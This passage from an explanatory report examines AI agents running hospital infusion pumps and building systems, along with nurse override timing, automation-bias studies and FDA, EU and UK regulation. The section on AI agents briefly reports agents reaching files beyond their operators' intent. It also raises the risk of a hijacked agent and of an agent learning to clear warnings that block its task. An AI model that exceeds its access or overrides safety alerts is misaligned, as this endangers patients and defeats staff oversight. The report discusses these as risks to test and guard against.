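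Evidence on deaths is less certain. The health economists McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated in 2023 that about 3 in 100 older patients on US Medicare normally die during a hospital stay, compared with about 4 in 100 of those already in hospital when a ransomware attack begins. They compared death rates statistically and did not review individual deaths. After a 2024 attack on a London pathology company, King's College Hospital investigated one patient's death and named a long wait for a blood test as one of several contributing factors.

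When a successful attack forces a hospital onto its backup procedures, the outage lasts more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. Holding the last safe drug rate is reasonable for minutes, but a hospital needs enough trained staff to run the infusions by hand during an outage of several weeks.

### What is known about AI agents

White expects agents to attract attackers because an agent already has access to a hospital's systems and can do several things at once. He warns that a hijacked agent could search every calendar, patient record and financial database before the IT department noticed. His article in SecurityInfoWatch describes no actual attack of this kind.

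Incidents elsewhere show that agents can reach systems or information that their operators did not intend them to reach. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. Both incidents involved computer systems and data, so neither shows what an agent with access to a pump or a door would do, or how quickly staff would stop it. Hospitals still have reason to test whether an agent can get past its access limits, instead of relying on its instructions to keep it within them.

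If an agent set a harmful infusion rate, the usual records might not show that the agent was the cause. The pump would have worked normally and logged a valid command. Staff might report a drug error without knowing that software had chosen the dose, and the pump's manufacturer would have no fault to correct and so no reason to issue a recall.

Guy's and St Thomas' dealt with a similar problem by requiring staff to say on its incident form whether an event was connected with the IT failure. A hospital could also ask staff whether an agent had issued or changed a command, and log the agent's version, the data it received and the commands it sent.

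The log would also show the total number of commands, which recall records lack. The 20-patient insulin ward described earlier would generate about 2.1 million rate decisions a year. If staff confirmed 12 harmful ones, the confirmed rate of harmful decisions would be one in 175,000. The true rate could be higher, because staff would not notice every harmful decision.

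## Studies of clinicians supervising and overriding automation

To protect a patient from an agent's harmful command, a nurse has to notice the command, work out what is wrong and correct it before it does harm, and each step takes time.

### A time budget for one wrong insulin rate

Suppose a pump like SAM's receives a falsely high blood sugar reading and raises the insulin rate far above what a sedated patient needs. Assume that the true blood sugar starts at 8 millimoles per litre and falls by 4 an hour, and that the patient is in danger below 3. Staff then have this long to prevent harm:

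(8 − 3) ÷ 4 = 1.25 hours, or 75 minutes

The pump cannot raise the alarm because its own reading is wrong, so we assume a separate sensor does. The nurse arrival times in the table are based on Bonafide and colleagues (2017), who filmed nurses in a US children's hospital. The nurses' median response time to a monitor alarm was 10.4 minutes, or 3.5 minutes if the nurse had only one patient. These figures are rounded below, and the other times are assumed.

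| Step | Alarm at 4, nurse has several patients | Alarm at 4, nurse has one patient | Alarm at 5, nurse has several patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the fall | 60 min | 60 min | 45 min |
| Reach the bedside | 10 min | 4 min | 10 min |
| Diagnose: repeat the test, check the pump | 5 min | 5 min | 5 min |
| Correct: stop the insulin, give glucose, wait for it to act | 5 min | 5 min | 5 min |
| Total | 80 min | 74 min | 65 min |
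| Time to spare | −5 min | 1 min | 10 min |

Stopping the insulin would not be enough alone, because the insulin already in the body keeps working for a while. In this example, raising the alarm threshold gains more time than giving the patient a dedicated nurse, but it would also produce more alarms for patients who are well.

Without the second sensor, the patient depends on the nurse's hourly blood test. A test 30 minutes after the error would show 6, a normal result, and the next test, at 90 minutes, would come 15 minutes too late. To catch the error at the first test, the nurse would have to notice that the pump was giving far too much insulin for that result.

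*Tight glycaemic control* studied a computer-supported insulin protocol in intensive care and found that 47% of blood sugar tests fell outside the protocol's time frame, possibly because of the extra work for nurses. Nurses surveyed for *Variability in Intravenous Insulin Infusion Management in Italian Intensive Care Units* reported different testing intervals for patients whose blood sugar had not yet stabilised. The paper recommends a clear procedure for delayed tests.

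A nurse has much less time to respond when a norepinephrine infusion stops. If the patient's blood pressure becomes dangerously low after five minutes, a nurse who arrives after four has one minute to find and correct the cause. The second pump or built-in controller suggested earlier would have to protect the patient until she could take over.

### Approving, monitoring and shutting down

How much time a person has also depends on the type of override.

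| Type of override | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | Accepts, changes or rejects a command before it reaches the pump | There may be too many commands to check properly |
| Monitoring with power to stop | Watches a pump that changes its own rate, and intervenes if something looks wrong | The wrong rate continues until somebody notices |
| Emergency shutdown | Cuts off the agent or the pump at once, perhaps without knowing the cause | The patient may lose a drug that he or she needs |

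Requiring a person to approve automated commands prevents harm only if that person checks each one. In a simulation described below, nurses took an average of 54 seconds to retrieve, check and confirm an automated insulin dose. At that speed, the 5,760 daily decisions in the 20-patient ward described earlier would take about 86 hours of nursing time a day, the work of three or four nurses around the clock.

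Monitoring takes less time but requires people to watch for rare events, which they do badly over long periods. Emergency shutdown is the fastest, but stopping an infusion of norepinephrine or some other drugs can be as dangerous as the error that prompted the shutdown. If propofol stops, a patient on a ventilator may wake up and pull out the breathing tube. Without insulin, a patient with type 1 diabetes can develop a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood within hours.

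A hospital needs one control that disconnects the agent and leaves the pump in a fallback state chosen for the drug, and a separate control that stops the infusion. After either action, the pump should show the nurse its current rate.

Disconnecting an agent that runs many pumps also creates a lot of work at once. If it controls 20 infusions and a nurse needs five minutes to check each, five nurses would take 20 minutes to check them all. Staff would have to know which patients to visit first, and the fallback rates would have to be safe for at least that long.

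### Nurses with and without an automated dose

The best evidence for approval comes from a simulation of insulin treatment in a US teaching hospital. *Smart agent system for insulin infusion protocol management* (Rosen, Romig and colleagues, 2021) had 20 critical-care nurses each work through six scenarios by hand and six with an automated system.

When nurses worked by hand, they found the current and previous blood sugar readings in the health record, calculated the hourly change, and used two tables to find the new rate. The automated system retrieved the readings and calculated the dose. The nurse could then accept or change that dose and had to confirm the rate at the pump. The system was called a "smart agent", but it followed the hospital's fixed protocol and did not choose its own treatment.

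| | By hand | With the automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong rates entered | 20 (17%) | 0 |
| Average time | 82.6 seconds | 53.6 seconds |

In six of the 20 errors, nurses changed the rate by the wrong amount, and in another six they changed it in the wrong direction. They also missed five necessary changes, stopped or paused two infusions by mistake, and made one unnecessary change. In one case, the protocol called for a rise from 4 to 6 units an hour, but the nurse reduced the rate to 2. Rosen and colleagues thought errors of up to 1 unit an hour were unlikely to cause severe harm before the next hourly test, but they expected the changes in the wrong direction and the mistaken stops to affect blood sugar significantly.

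In a similar simulation at the University of Maryland Medical Center, reported by MDedge, 51 nurses made 82 dosing errors in 357 responses with a paper protocol (23%) and 4 in 357 with a computer version (1%). Manual calculation is error-prone because each step depends on the one before. A developer interviewed by Healthcare in Europe listed six places where it goes wrong, including treating a two-hour change in blood sugar as an hourly one.

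These large improvements show that software is better at arithmetic, but they are not evidence that nurses can supervise it. The automated system in Rosen and colleagues' study always recommended the correct dose, so a nurse who accepted every recommendation without checking would have scored perfectly. The researchers also left out scenarios in which the nurse needed to pause or stop the infusion, and did not test nurses' awareness of the patient's overall condition.

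The comparison left out the second nurse who normally checks a manual calculation. That check might have caught some of the 20 errors, though it would have taken more time. With zero errors in 120 scenarios, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2.5% by the rule of three, or higher if some nurses are more error-prone than others.

Nurses sometimes reject a computer's recommended dose. *Second pilot trials of the STAR-Liege protocol for tight glycemic control* describes software that recommended insulin rates and testing intervals for intensive care patients. A new version lengthened the average interval between tests from 1.1 to 2.1 hours, and nurses overrode its insulin rates more often than the old version's. The researchers attributed this partly to a lack of trust, especially when the next test was further away. When a three-hour interval was available, nurses chose two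 hours 31% of the time. Testing earlier is a cautious kind of override, because it gives the nurse more information without changing the drug.

### When the advice is wrong

In the insulin example, the nurse finds that the pump shows high blood sugar while the alarm indicates low blood sugar. If she trusts the pump and silences the alarm, the patient is in danger even though she arrived in time. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. Researchers have measured it by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

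Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main set.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

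More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced misread more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. Almost a third of the suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, yet many radiologists still followed them. Users would have less reason to doubt a system that erred once in a thousand cases.

Explaining an AI model's predictions may not help clinicians much when the model is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure. Clinicians made the right diagnosis 73% of the time without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the unaided level, and the difference between advice with and without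 highlighting could easily have been due to chance.

Doctors did much better when Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested advice on sepsis in a mock intensive care unit. The 38 doctors rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. The unsafe doses were chosen to be dangerous, and a grossly wrong dose is probably easier to recognise than a mammogram placed in the wrong category. Eye tracking showed that the doctors looked longer at unsafe recommendations but did not look more at the patient's monitor or chart to find out what was wrong.

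At those rates, most of the recommendations doctors rejected would be safe on a ward where bad advice was rare. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors would stop about 18 of them but also reject 284 safe ones. Whether that made patients safer would depend on what the doctors did instead of following the rejected advice.

All three experiments tested approval. Participants looked at one recommendation at a time and knew that a decision was due. Monitoring is harder because nothing tells the nurse when to look. A better test of the proposed agents would have nurses care for several simulated patients over a whole shift while an agent ran the infusions. Researchers could plant two or three errors, including some plausible ones, and record how long the nurses took to notice, diagnose and correct each. No such study of a language-model agent is known.

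### Alarms that need no action

Most alarms need no response, which makes it hard for a hospital to rely on them to tell nurses when to look. In the 2017 study by Bonafide and colleagues, monitors produced 11,745 alarms for 100 children over 551 hours of video, and only 50 of them needed action. In an earlier study by the same group, nurses responded more slowly when many alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action.

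The nurses' median response time to alarms for a possibly fatal heart rhythm was 1.2 minutes, so some of their slower responses to other alarms reflected judgment about which alarms mattered, not carelessness. Their responses also became about 15% slower with each hour of the shift. An agent's failure could be a particular problem because its first sign might be an ordinary alarm that nurses have good reason to leave for a few minutes.

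Infusion pumps add both operational alarms, which signal problems such as a blockage or an empty bag, and programming alerts, which warn of a dose outside the drug library's limits. Mamdani and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yu, Obuseh and DeLaurentis, which found an average of two operational alarms per infusion but only one programming alert for every 48 infusions. Staff resolved about three-quarters of the alarms within a minute, but 8% took more than four minutes. At those rates, a patient with ten infusions would have about 20 operational alarms, one or two of which would last longer than four minutes. An alarm that long may be harmless during an antibiotic infusion, but not during a norepinephrine infusion.

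Nurses can also avoid pump warnings by bypassing the drug library. In a trial of smart pumps with heart surgery patients, Rothschild and colleagues (2005) found that staff did this in about a quarter of infusions. The pumps did not measurably reduce serious medication errors.

Override rates are hard to interpret because pump logs record that a nurse continued past a warning, but usually not whether she was right. Nanji and colleagues (2018) reviewed a different kind of warning, the alerts doctors see when they order drugs in hospital. Doctors overrode 73% of them, and the reviewers judged about 60% of those overrides appropriate. A hospital that tried only to reduce overrides might therefore discourage many good decisions. It would learn more by reviewing a sample of overrides and the patients' outcomes.

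An agent would not develop alert fatigue, but it might learn or be told to clear warnings that block its task. If it sends doses directly to pumps, the hospital should have a nurse called whenever a soft-limit alert occurs. Otherwise the software that proposed the dose would also decide whether to override the warning about it.

### Losing practice

Clinicians also need to be able to do the job themselves when they take over from automation. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this in four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps during colonoscopy. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, and after the introduction they used AI in some examinations but not others.

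Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This result is consistent with doctors losing some skill or attention after getting used to AI, but does not prove that they did, because the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. The result also may not apply to infusions. Finding a polyp is a visual skill, whereas a nurse who takes over an infusion has to calculate a rate, check the line and decide whether the drug is working.

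Practice alone may not prevent errors either. In Rosen and colleagues' simulation, nurses who used the insulin protocol more than once a week made errors in 22% of manual scenarios, compared with 15% for those who used it once a month. The more frequent group had only three nurses, so the 22% probably represents four errors in 18 scenarios. This result doesn't suggest that practice is harmful, but it shows that experienced staff can still make basic mistakes.

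A hospital could ask nurses to run infusions by hand on one shift a month to keep up their skills. But at an error rate of 17%, a nurse who reset an insulin rate hourly for 12 hours would enter about two wrong rates if nobody double-checked them. Practising on simulated patients would be safer, and the simulations could include failures that nurses rarely see, such as a false sensor reading or an agent that stops responding.

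### What staff and patients expect

*Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) reports the SAM project's 2019 interviews with 26 people about the insulin pump. The interviewees were 13 staff and four former intensive care patients from one English hospital, five technology developers, and four people involved in regulation and standards. Each interview lasted 20 to 45 minutes.

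Nurses in intensive care often spend a whole shift with one patient. Staff said a manual override on an automated infusion pump would help them feel in control. Some had seen colleagues lose skills after earlier systems arrived, and they worried that people would trust the pump too much and be unable to take over when it failed. One developer compared the nurse's new job to monitoring a nuclear power plant from a control room, which requires different training from operating a pump.

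A nurse doubted that automation would save much time, because she checks her pumps while assessing the patient. "I don't spend ten minutes just looking at my pumps," she said. Rosen and colleagues' measurements partly support her, since a saving of 29 seconds per dose change comes to about 12 minutes a day for a patient whose infusion rate changes hourly. A nurse who no longer visits the pump may also lose a chance to notice that the patient looks worse.

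The four patients were generally positive about AI, and one said that people tend to trust whatever the NHS approves. All of them also valued nurses' company. Nurses could spend any time that automation saves with patients, but managers could equally use it to give each nurse more patients, and nurses would then take longer to reach the bedside.

Interviewees expected a detailed electronic record to make accidents easier to investigate, but some feared that clinicians would be blamed by default. One nurse imagined a patient dying because the pump had stopped giving noradrenaline (norepinephrine) and asked, "Is it good enough to say well the pump didn't tell me?"

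The interviews show which problems people thought of, but not how often those problems would arise. None of the interviewees had used the pump, all were in the UK, and they were interviewed before the pandemic and before hospitals had language-model agents. Four patients cannot represent everyone who has been in intensive care, and the sickest patients may have been unable to take part.

Mamdani and colleagues' panel of US and Canadian experts agreed unanimously that the top priority for workflow was to trigger only clinically meaningful alarms. The panel also proposed software that records what nurses do after an alarm and then suggests how to respond. This could spread good habits, but the software could also classify an alarm as safe to ignore just because nurses often ignore it.

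The panel also proposed a mobile device that shows infusion data and ranks alarms, so that staff need fewer bedside checks. This conflicts with the English nurse's account of why she goes to the bedside. The panel tested neither approach and had no patients and no members chosen to speak as bedside nurses. Research on automatic ventilators does not settle the matter. *Effects of closed loop ventilation on ventilator settings*, a review of six commercial systems, found fewer manual adjustments with some of them, but little research on total workload and few reports on safety.

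Wells and Park give more weight to the work that AI creates. They identified tools through nurse focus groups, industry and news sources, and workshop feedback. Their composite nurse spends part of her shift looking for errors in AI-written summaries and orders, and a remote "virtual nurse" interrupts her at one bedside to send her to another. They also found that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible for the tools' mistakes. Focus groups can reveal such problems but cannot measure how common they are across hospitals.

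In a survey by National Nurses United, a US nurses' union critical of AI in hospitals, 40% of nurses in facilities with automated predictions of patients' outcomes, complications or discharge needs said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement (Advisory Board, 2024). Nurses with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. A nurse who disagrees with a score can still act on her own judgement, but an AI agent using the uncorrected score may change the patient's treatment.

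### When, to whom, what and how

Even a well-trained nurse can fail if the pump hands over control badly. The SAM team asked when a pump should hand over control, to whom, what information it should pass on, and how.

A hospital educator gave the SAM interviewers a difficult case. Insulin is running at 4 millilitres an hour, the top of the planned range, but the patient's blood sugar is 25 and has not fallen after 15 minutes. Should the pump go up to 6, 8 or 12, and when should it detect that something else is wrong? The patient may need more insulin because of steroids or adrenaline, or may be receiving sugar in the fluid that carries another drug. The line might also be blocked, in which case a higher rate would not help and the patient could receive a surge of insulin when the blockage cleared. One possible rule is to stop increasing the rate and call someone once two increases in a row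 have had no effect.

If staff need 20 minutes to arrive, diagnose and correct a problem, the pump must alert them at least 20 minutes before the patient is likely to come to harm. An alert sent only when the pump reaches a hard limit may be too late.

The bedside nurse can check the line and repeat the blood test, but may need a doctor to authorise a rate above the guideline. If the nurse is on a break, the pump has to alert whoever is covering. It should keep alerting until a named person accepts, because when a message goes to a whole team, each person may think someone else has answered.

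**What.** The nurse needs enough information to avoid starting from nothing. For this patient, the pump could show:

- blood sugar of 25, unchanged for 15 minutes, and the time of the last independent test
- the current rate of 4 millilitres an hour and the last two increases
- the reason for the handover, that insulin is not having the expected effect
- what the pump will do until someone takes over

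A language-model agent could add relevant facts from the chart, such as a steroid dose an hour earlier. It should separate those facts from its own explanation, since a confident but wrong explanation could lead the nurse to the same mistake.

The handover of control needs a sound or message that staff can distinguish from routine alarms, and it should appear on the pump as well as any phone or central screen. The pump must also show who is in control. If the nurse silences the alarm, the pump should not treat that as accepting control, because she may only want quiet while she examines the patient.

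Handing control back to the pump needs the same care. Suppose the nurse finds a disconnected line, reconnects it and gives a separate manual dose of insulin. If the pump restarts without a record of that dose, it may add more insulin while the manual dose is still working. Before automatic control resumes, the nurse should enter the dose she gave, confirm the blood sugar with a fresh test, and choose when the pump takes over.

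## Regulations, standards and official guidance

A nurse who takes over from an automatic pump depends on the manufacturer's design choices, such as how long the pump holds its last rate and what its screen shows. A regulator reviews those choices only if the controlling software is a medical device. If an agent ran infusions, doors and fans, only some of its functions would be medical devices.

### When software becomes a medical device

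In the US, a product is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, whatever technology it uses. A formula and a language-model agent therefore both qualify if they are intended to change a norepinephrine infusion rate.

Congress excluded some software that only advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device. The software must meet all four conditions for this exclusion, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The table applies the conditions to the norepinephrine agent and to one of FDA's examples, a program that suggests intravenous fluids.

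| Condition | Program that suggests fluids | Agent that sets norepinephrine |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images or signals | Meets it: reads daily laboratory results | Fails: reads a continuous pressure signal |
| Works with medical information about the patient | Meets it | Meets it only for what it reads in the chart |
| Supports a clinician's decision | Meets it: lists several fluids | Fails: changes the rate itself |
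| Lets the clinician check the basis of the advice | Meets it if the software explains its reasons | Fails: the decision is too urgent |

Some agents would be close to the limit of the exclusion. FDA counts a single blood pressure result as medical information but repeated measurements as a pattern, and software that analyzes a pattern is not excluded. FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two. An agent that looked up the latest pressure in the chart every 15 minutes and recommended a dose would fall somewhere between them.

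FDA argues that people rely too heavily on automated advice when they have no time to consider anything else, so software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth condition. But the agency has not defined which decisions are urgent, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out. One of FDA's examples gives a rough idea. FDA can choose not to enforce its rules on a program that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke, but it still oversees the same program if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

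### Why a general agent is hard to classify

The FDA has experience with software that commands a pump. A regulatory record reproduced by Innolitics describes Medtronic's SmartGuard, a software-only controller that adjusts background insulin and gives correction doses. It runs inside a compatible pump and uses glucose readings and information the user enters. The FDA can review a product like this because its purpose, inputs and outputs are specified.

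A hospital might buy a general office agent and connect it to its pumps, even though the agent's supplier never claimed that it could treat patients and the pumps' manufacturer never tested the two together. Because the hospital supplied the medical purpose, it may have unintentionally become the manufacturer of a new device. How FDA would treat a hospital that did this for its own patients is unsettled.

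FDA's *Assurance Case Report (guidance section 6)* defines an infusion pump system to include any device or system connected to the pump, by wire or wirelessly. Pump manufacturers should therefore consider what a connected AI agent could do to the pump, but the definition does not settle whether the agent needs its own authorisation.

FDA can also regulate one function of a product without regulating the others. In ordinary software, engineers can often separate the code that books beds from the code that calculates doses. But a language-model agent may use the same model for both, so a change meant to improve bed booking could also alter dosing.

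### What FDA expects of a closed loop

The most detailed official guidance on software like the norepinephrine controller is FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). It covers devices that automatically adjust a treatment based on patient measurements, including systems that control the delivery of fluids or blood pressure drugs. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer can justify another approach.

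In its system description, a manufacturer should draw the whole loop, from sensor to controller to pump to patient, and describe every automatic mode, fallback mode and setting that staff can change. It should also state whether the software chooses the treatment target. FDA's review would therefore still cover an agent that set only the target pressure and left the dose to a formula.

FDA also wants manufacturers to compare the device with current care. For example, a doctor may consider the patient's skin, urine output and recent bleeding before raising norepinephrine, while the controller uses only the blood pressure. A rule from a clinical study may also work differently in a machine. Suppose nurses in a study raised the insulin rate by 1 unit/hour each time an hourly test was too high. A controller that applied the same rule every five minutes could raise the rate by 12 units/hour within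 an hour.

A sensor that is accurate enough for a bedside monitor may not be accurate enough for a closed loop. A pulse oximeter, for instance, estimates the oxygen in arterial blood by shining light through a finger. If it reads 94% when the true value is 91%, a nurse has other signs to go by, but a controller with a target of 94% will keep the patient at 91% for as long as it runs.

Manufacturers should therefore measure the sensor's accuracy, delay and drift in the patients who will use the device, and decide what the controller does when the signal is poor or missing. They should also check recalls and injury reports for any existing pump or monitor they build into the loop. A company that used BD's recalled infusion sets would have to deal with their inaccuracy at low flow rates, even if its controller worked perfectly.

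FDA suggests limits on the infusion rate, how fast that rate changes and the total amount delivered, including any drug that has not yet taken effect. Sarkar's cap on active insulin is an example of a limit on the total. Manufacturers should also test control loops that may affect each other. For example, propofol lowers blood pressure, so a controller that gives more of it to deepen anaesthesia can cause a second controller to give more norepinephrine.

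A closed-loop infusion system can hold blood pressure on target while a patient bleeds, so the monitor's alarm may never sound. The FDA recommends that such systems show how much drug the patient has received, with alarms where necessary, and warn staff when the pump has been at its maximum rate for longer than expected.

If a sensor comes loose, a pump might switch to a fallback mode in which it continues at a preset rate and alerts staff. The manufacturer has to consider how quickly staff can respond and whether they have the training and access to take over. FDA also recommends a log of mode changes, clinicians' interventions and system settings, which investigators could use after an accident.

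**Human factors.** The FDA lists four ways automation can affect staff: they may check less often, trust the output too much, lose track of the patient's condition or get out of practice. These effects are hard to predict, so testing in a simulated ward may not be enough, and the FDA says some devices may need testing during real care.

If safety depends on a nurse noticing a dangerous condition and intervening, FDA wants the manufacturer to provide test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. An instruction in the manual to watch for trouble is not enough. For the wrong insulin rate described earlier, the test would have to show that nurses with their usual workload could respond within the 75 minutes available. FDA also suggests that trainees experience automation failures in practice sessions.

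**Testing.** Before a patient trial, engineers can test the system in animals, in a full simulation, or by connecting the real device to a simulated patient. In the third kind of test, a real pump could deliver into a measuring instrument while a computer calculates the patient's blood pressure and a signal generator sends it to the real sensor input. Engineers have to measure any delay the test equipment adds. They should also check the simulated patient against data not used to build it, and stress the device with realistic worst cases such as sensor noise, a failed pump or a change in another drug.

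FDA says the guidance is not intended to give specific recommendations on machine learning, but it asks manufacturers to describe a learned controller's design, training process and training data, and to show that the data represent the intended patients. A manufacturer that builds a controller on another company's language model may be unable to supply this information.

### The standards behind the guidance

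FDA relies heavily on ISO 14971, an international standard on risk management for all medical devices. A manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be, reduces the risk, and keeps checking its conclusions after the device goes on sale. The standard does not set one acceptable level of risk for every device, so the manufacturer has to justify its own criteria, much as in a safety case.

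IEC 60601-1-10 covers controllers that respond to a measurement of the patient. According to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy on medical device rules, the standard requires the manufacturer to consider delays, differences between patients and disturbances to the control loop, to specify how the device behaves in normal and worst-case conditions, and to limit its output where necessary. It also sets requirements for logging, usability, and verification and validation. The standard permits a controller spread over several devices, so a sensor, a hospital server and a pump could form one system.

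A separate standard, IEC 60601-1-8, covers alarm systems on medical electrical equipment. It helps manufacturers design a control that pauses an alarm, but it was not written for software that decides, in place of a nurse, when to pause one.

### Changes after approval

A learned controller may need retraining after it goes on sale. In the US, a manufacturer can ask FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will test them and assess their effects. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application each time. FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

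This kind of plan would suit an insulin model that its manufacturer retrained on data from more hospitals, using a fixed set of tests and keeping the same limits on the infusion rate. A plan would be much harder to write for an agent built on another company's language model. If that company replaced the model on its own schedule, the manufacturer could not describe the change in advance and might not know about it.

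FDA already recommends that makers of closed-loop devices have a process for detecting changes to third-party components. Michelle Tarver, who runs FDA's device centre, said in April 2026 that the agency planned to finalise its 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, according to MedTech Dive. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists further guidance on planned changes among the centre's priorities for the year.

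### FDA's 2026 paper on generative AI and agents

On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and invites comments until 19 October. According to Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, the discussion paper would assess risk on two scales. The first runs from software that does not direct any action, through software that directs an action and software that acts under a clinician's supervision, to fully autonomous software. The second measures how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be.

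An agent that changed norepinephrine doses without approval would be at the top of both scales. If it queued each change for a doctor to approve, it would move down one step on the autonomy scale, but the possible harm to the patient would stay the same. Drafting a discharge letter would normally carry much less risk, though omitting a drug allergy could still be serious.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA considers agents separately, and that some might be medical devices, depending on what they do. FDA proposes no special framework for agents, but asks whether those that plan several steps or use outside tools need extra evaluation and oversight. FDA's risk scales do not correspond to particular tests or to the existing device classes, so a manufacturer cannot yet use them to work out what evidence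 it needs.

The paper compares evaluating such devices to training and licensing doctors. Standard tests would come first, followed by clinical checks such as running the software in shadow mode or observing it with actors playing patients. The FDA would evaluate the finished product, not just the language model inside it. Model suppliers could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information that device makers could refer to, which might ease the problem of unseen training data.

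FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz says the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice. For a pump, patients would bear some of the risk from faults not found before approval, and faults can easily go unreported, as earlier sections showed.

Uncertainty about these rules affects what companies build. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, says many companies are waiting for FDA to clarify its requirements and that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig."

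### The European Union

Under EU law, the proposed pump controller is a class III medical device, the highest risk class. Rule 22 of the Medical Device Regulation puts a treatment device in this class if it has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines the treatment, and gives closed-loop systems as an example. The Johner Institute thinks the wording is too broad because it could also cover dialysis machines and ventilators, but a closed-loop system for insulin or norepinephrine clearly falls under the rule. An independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess a class III device before it goes on sale.

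The same law requires software to be designed for repeatability and reliability. The manufacturer of a language-model agent would have to show that variations in the agent's output could not cause unsafe differences in treatment, perhaps by limiting the agent's choices to a short list of targets.

The AI Act applies alongside medical device law. An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess that device. The Act adds duties on data quality, record-keeping, accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. The manufacturer can cover both sets of requirements in one assessment.

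Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a stop in a safe state. A stop button that only cut off a norepinephrine infusion would therefore not be enough. The Act does not require a person to approve every action, so a pump could adjust its own rate under supervision.

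Hospitals must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital that gives a general-purpose AI system a new, high-risk purpose can also take on the legal duties of the system's provider. The Act is therefore clearer than US law about who is responsible when a hospital connects an AI agent designed for office work to an infusion pump, although the hospital may lack the information it needs to carry out the provider's duties.

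Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists separately, such as some biometric systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A pump controller sold in 2027 would still need approval under device law, but its manufacturer would not yet have to meet Article 14. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly.

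The European Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, where most of the duties for high-risk systems would no longer apply to them directly. Hospitals planning for 2028 may therefore face different rules from today's.

### The United Kingdom

In England, two mandatory NHS standards cover the clinical safety of health IT. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the product. Both the manufacturer and the organisation must keep a log of hazards, write a clinical safety case, and appoint a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician.

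The second standard requires each hospital to assess its own use of a product and to reassess it after significant changes. This is especially useful for an agent, because its hazards can differ between a hospital that connects it only to appointment records and one that connects it to infusion pumps. But the standards cover health IT, so a building agent that could slow an isolation-room fan might never go through this process.

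A pump controller would also need to comply with UK medical device law, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. Meeting the NHS standards does not replace device approval.

The MHRA is still working out how to regulate newer kinds of AI. Since 2024 it has run the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators examine what evidence particular products need. The first group of products included language-model tools for radiology reports and clinical guidelines, but nothing that controlled a drug infusion. In September 2025 the agency launched a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on new rules. Until those rules exist, manufacturers of agents have to comply with device law written mainly for products that change less often.

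### Cybersecurity advice for building agents

Medical device regulators provide little guidance on fans and locks. FDA's decision-support guidance gives retina-scanning software that controls entry to a building as an example of software that is not a medical device. Fire codes and ventilation standards still apply, but they set requirements for the door or the room and generally do not specify how to test an AI program that controls it.

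The most relevant advice on AI comes from national cybersecurity agencies. In December 2025, CISA in the US, its Australian counterpart and several partners, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, use it only where it has a clear benefit, test it before deployment, and keep people responsible for safety. They warn against letting language models make safety decisions in operational technology.

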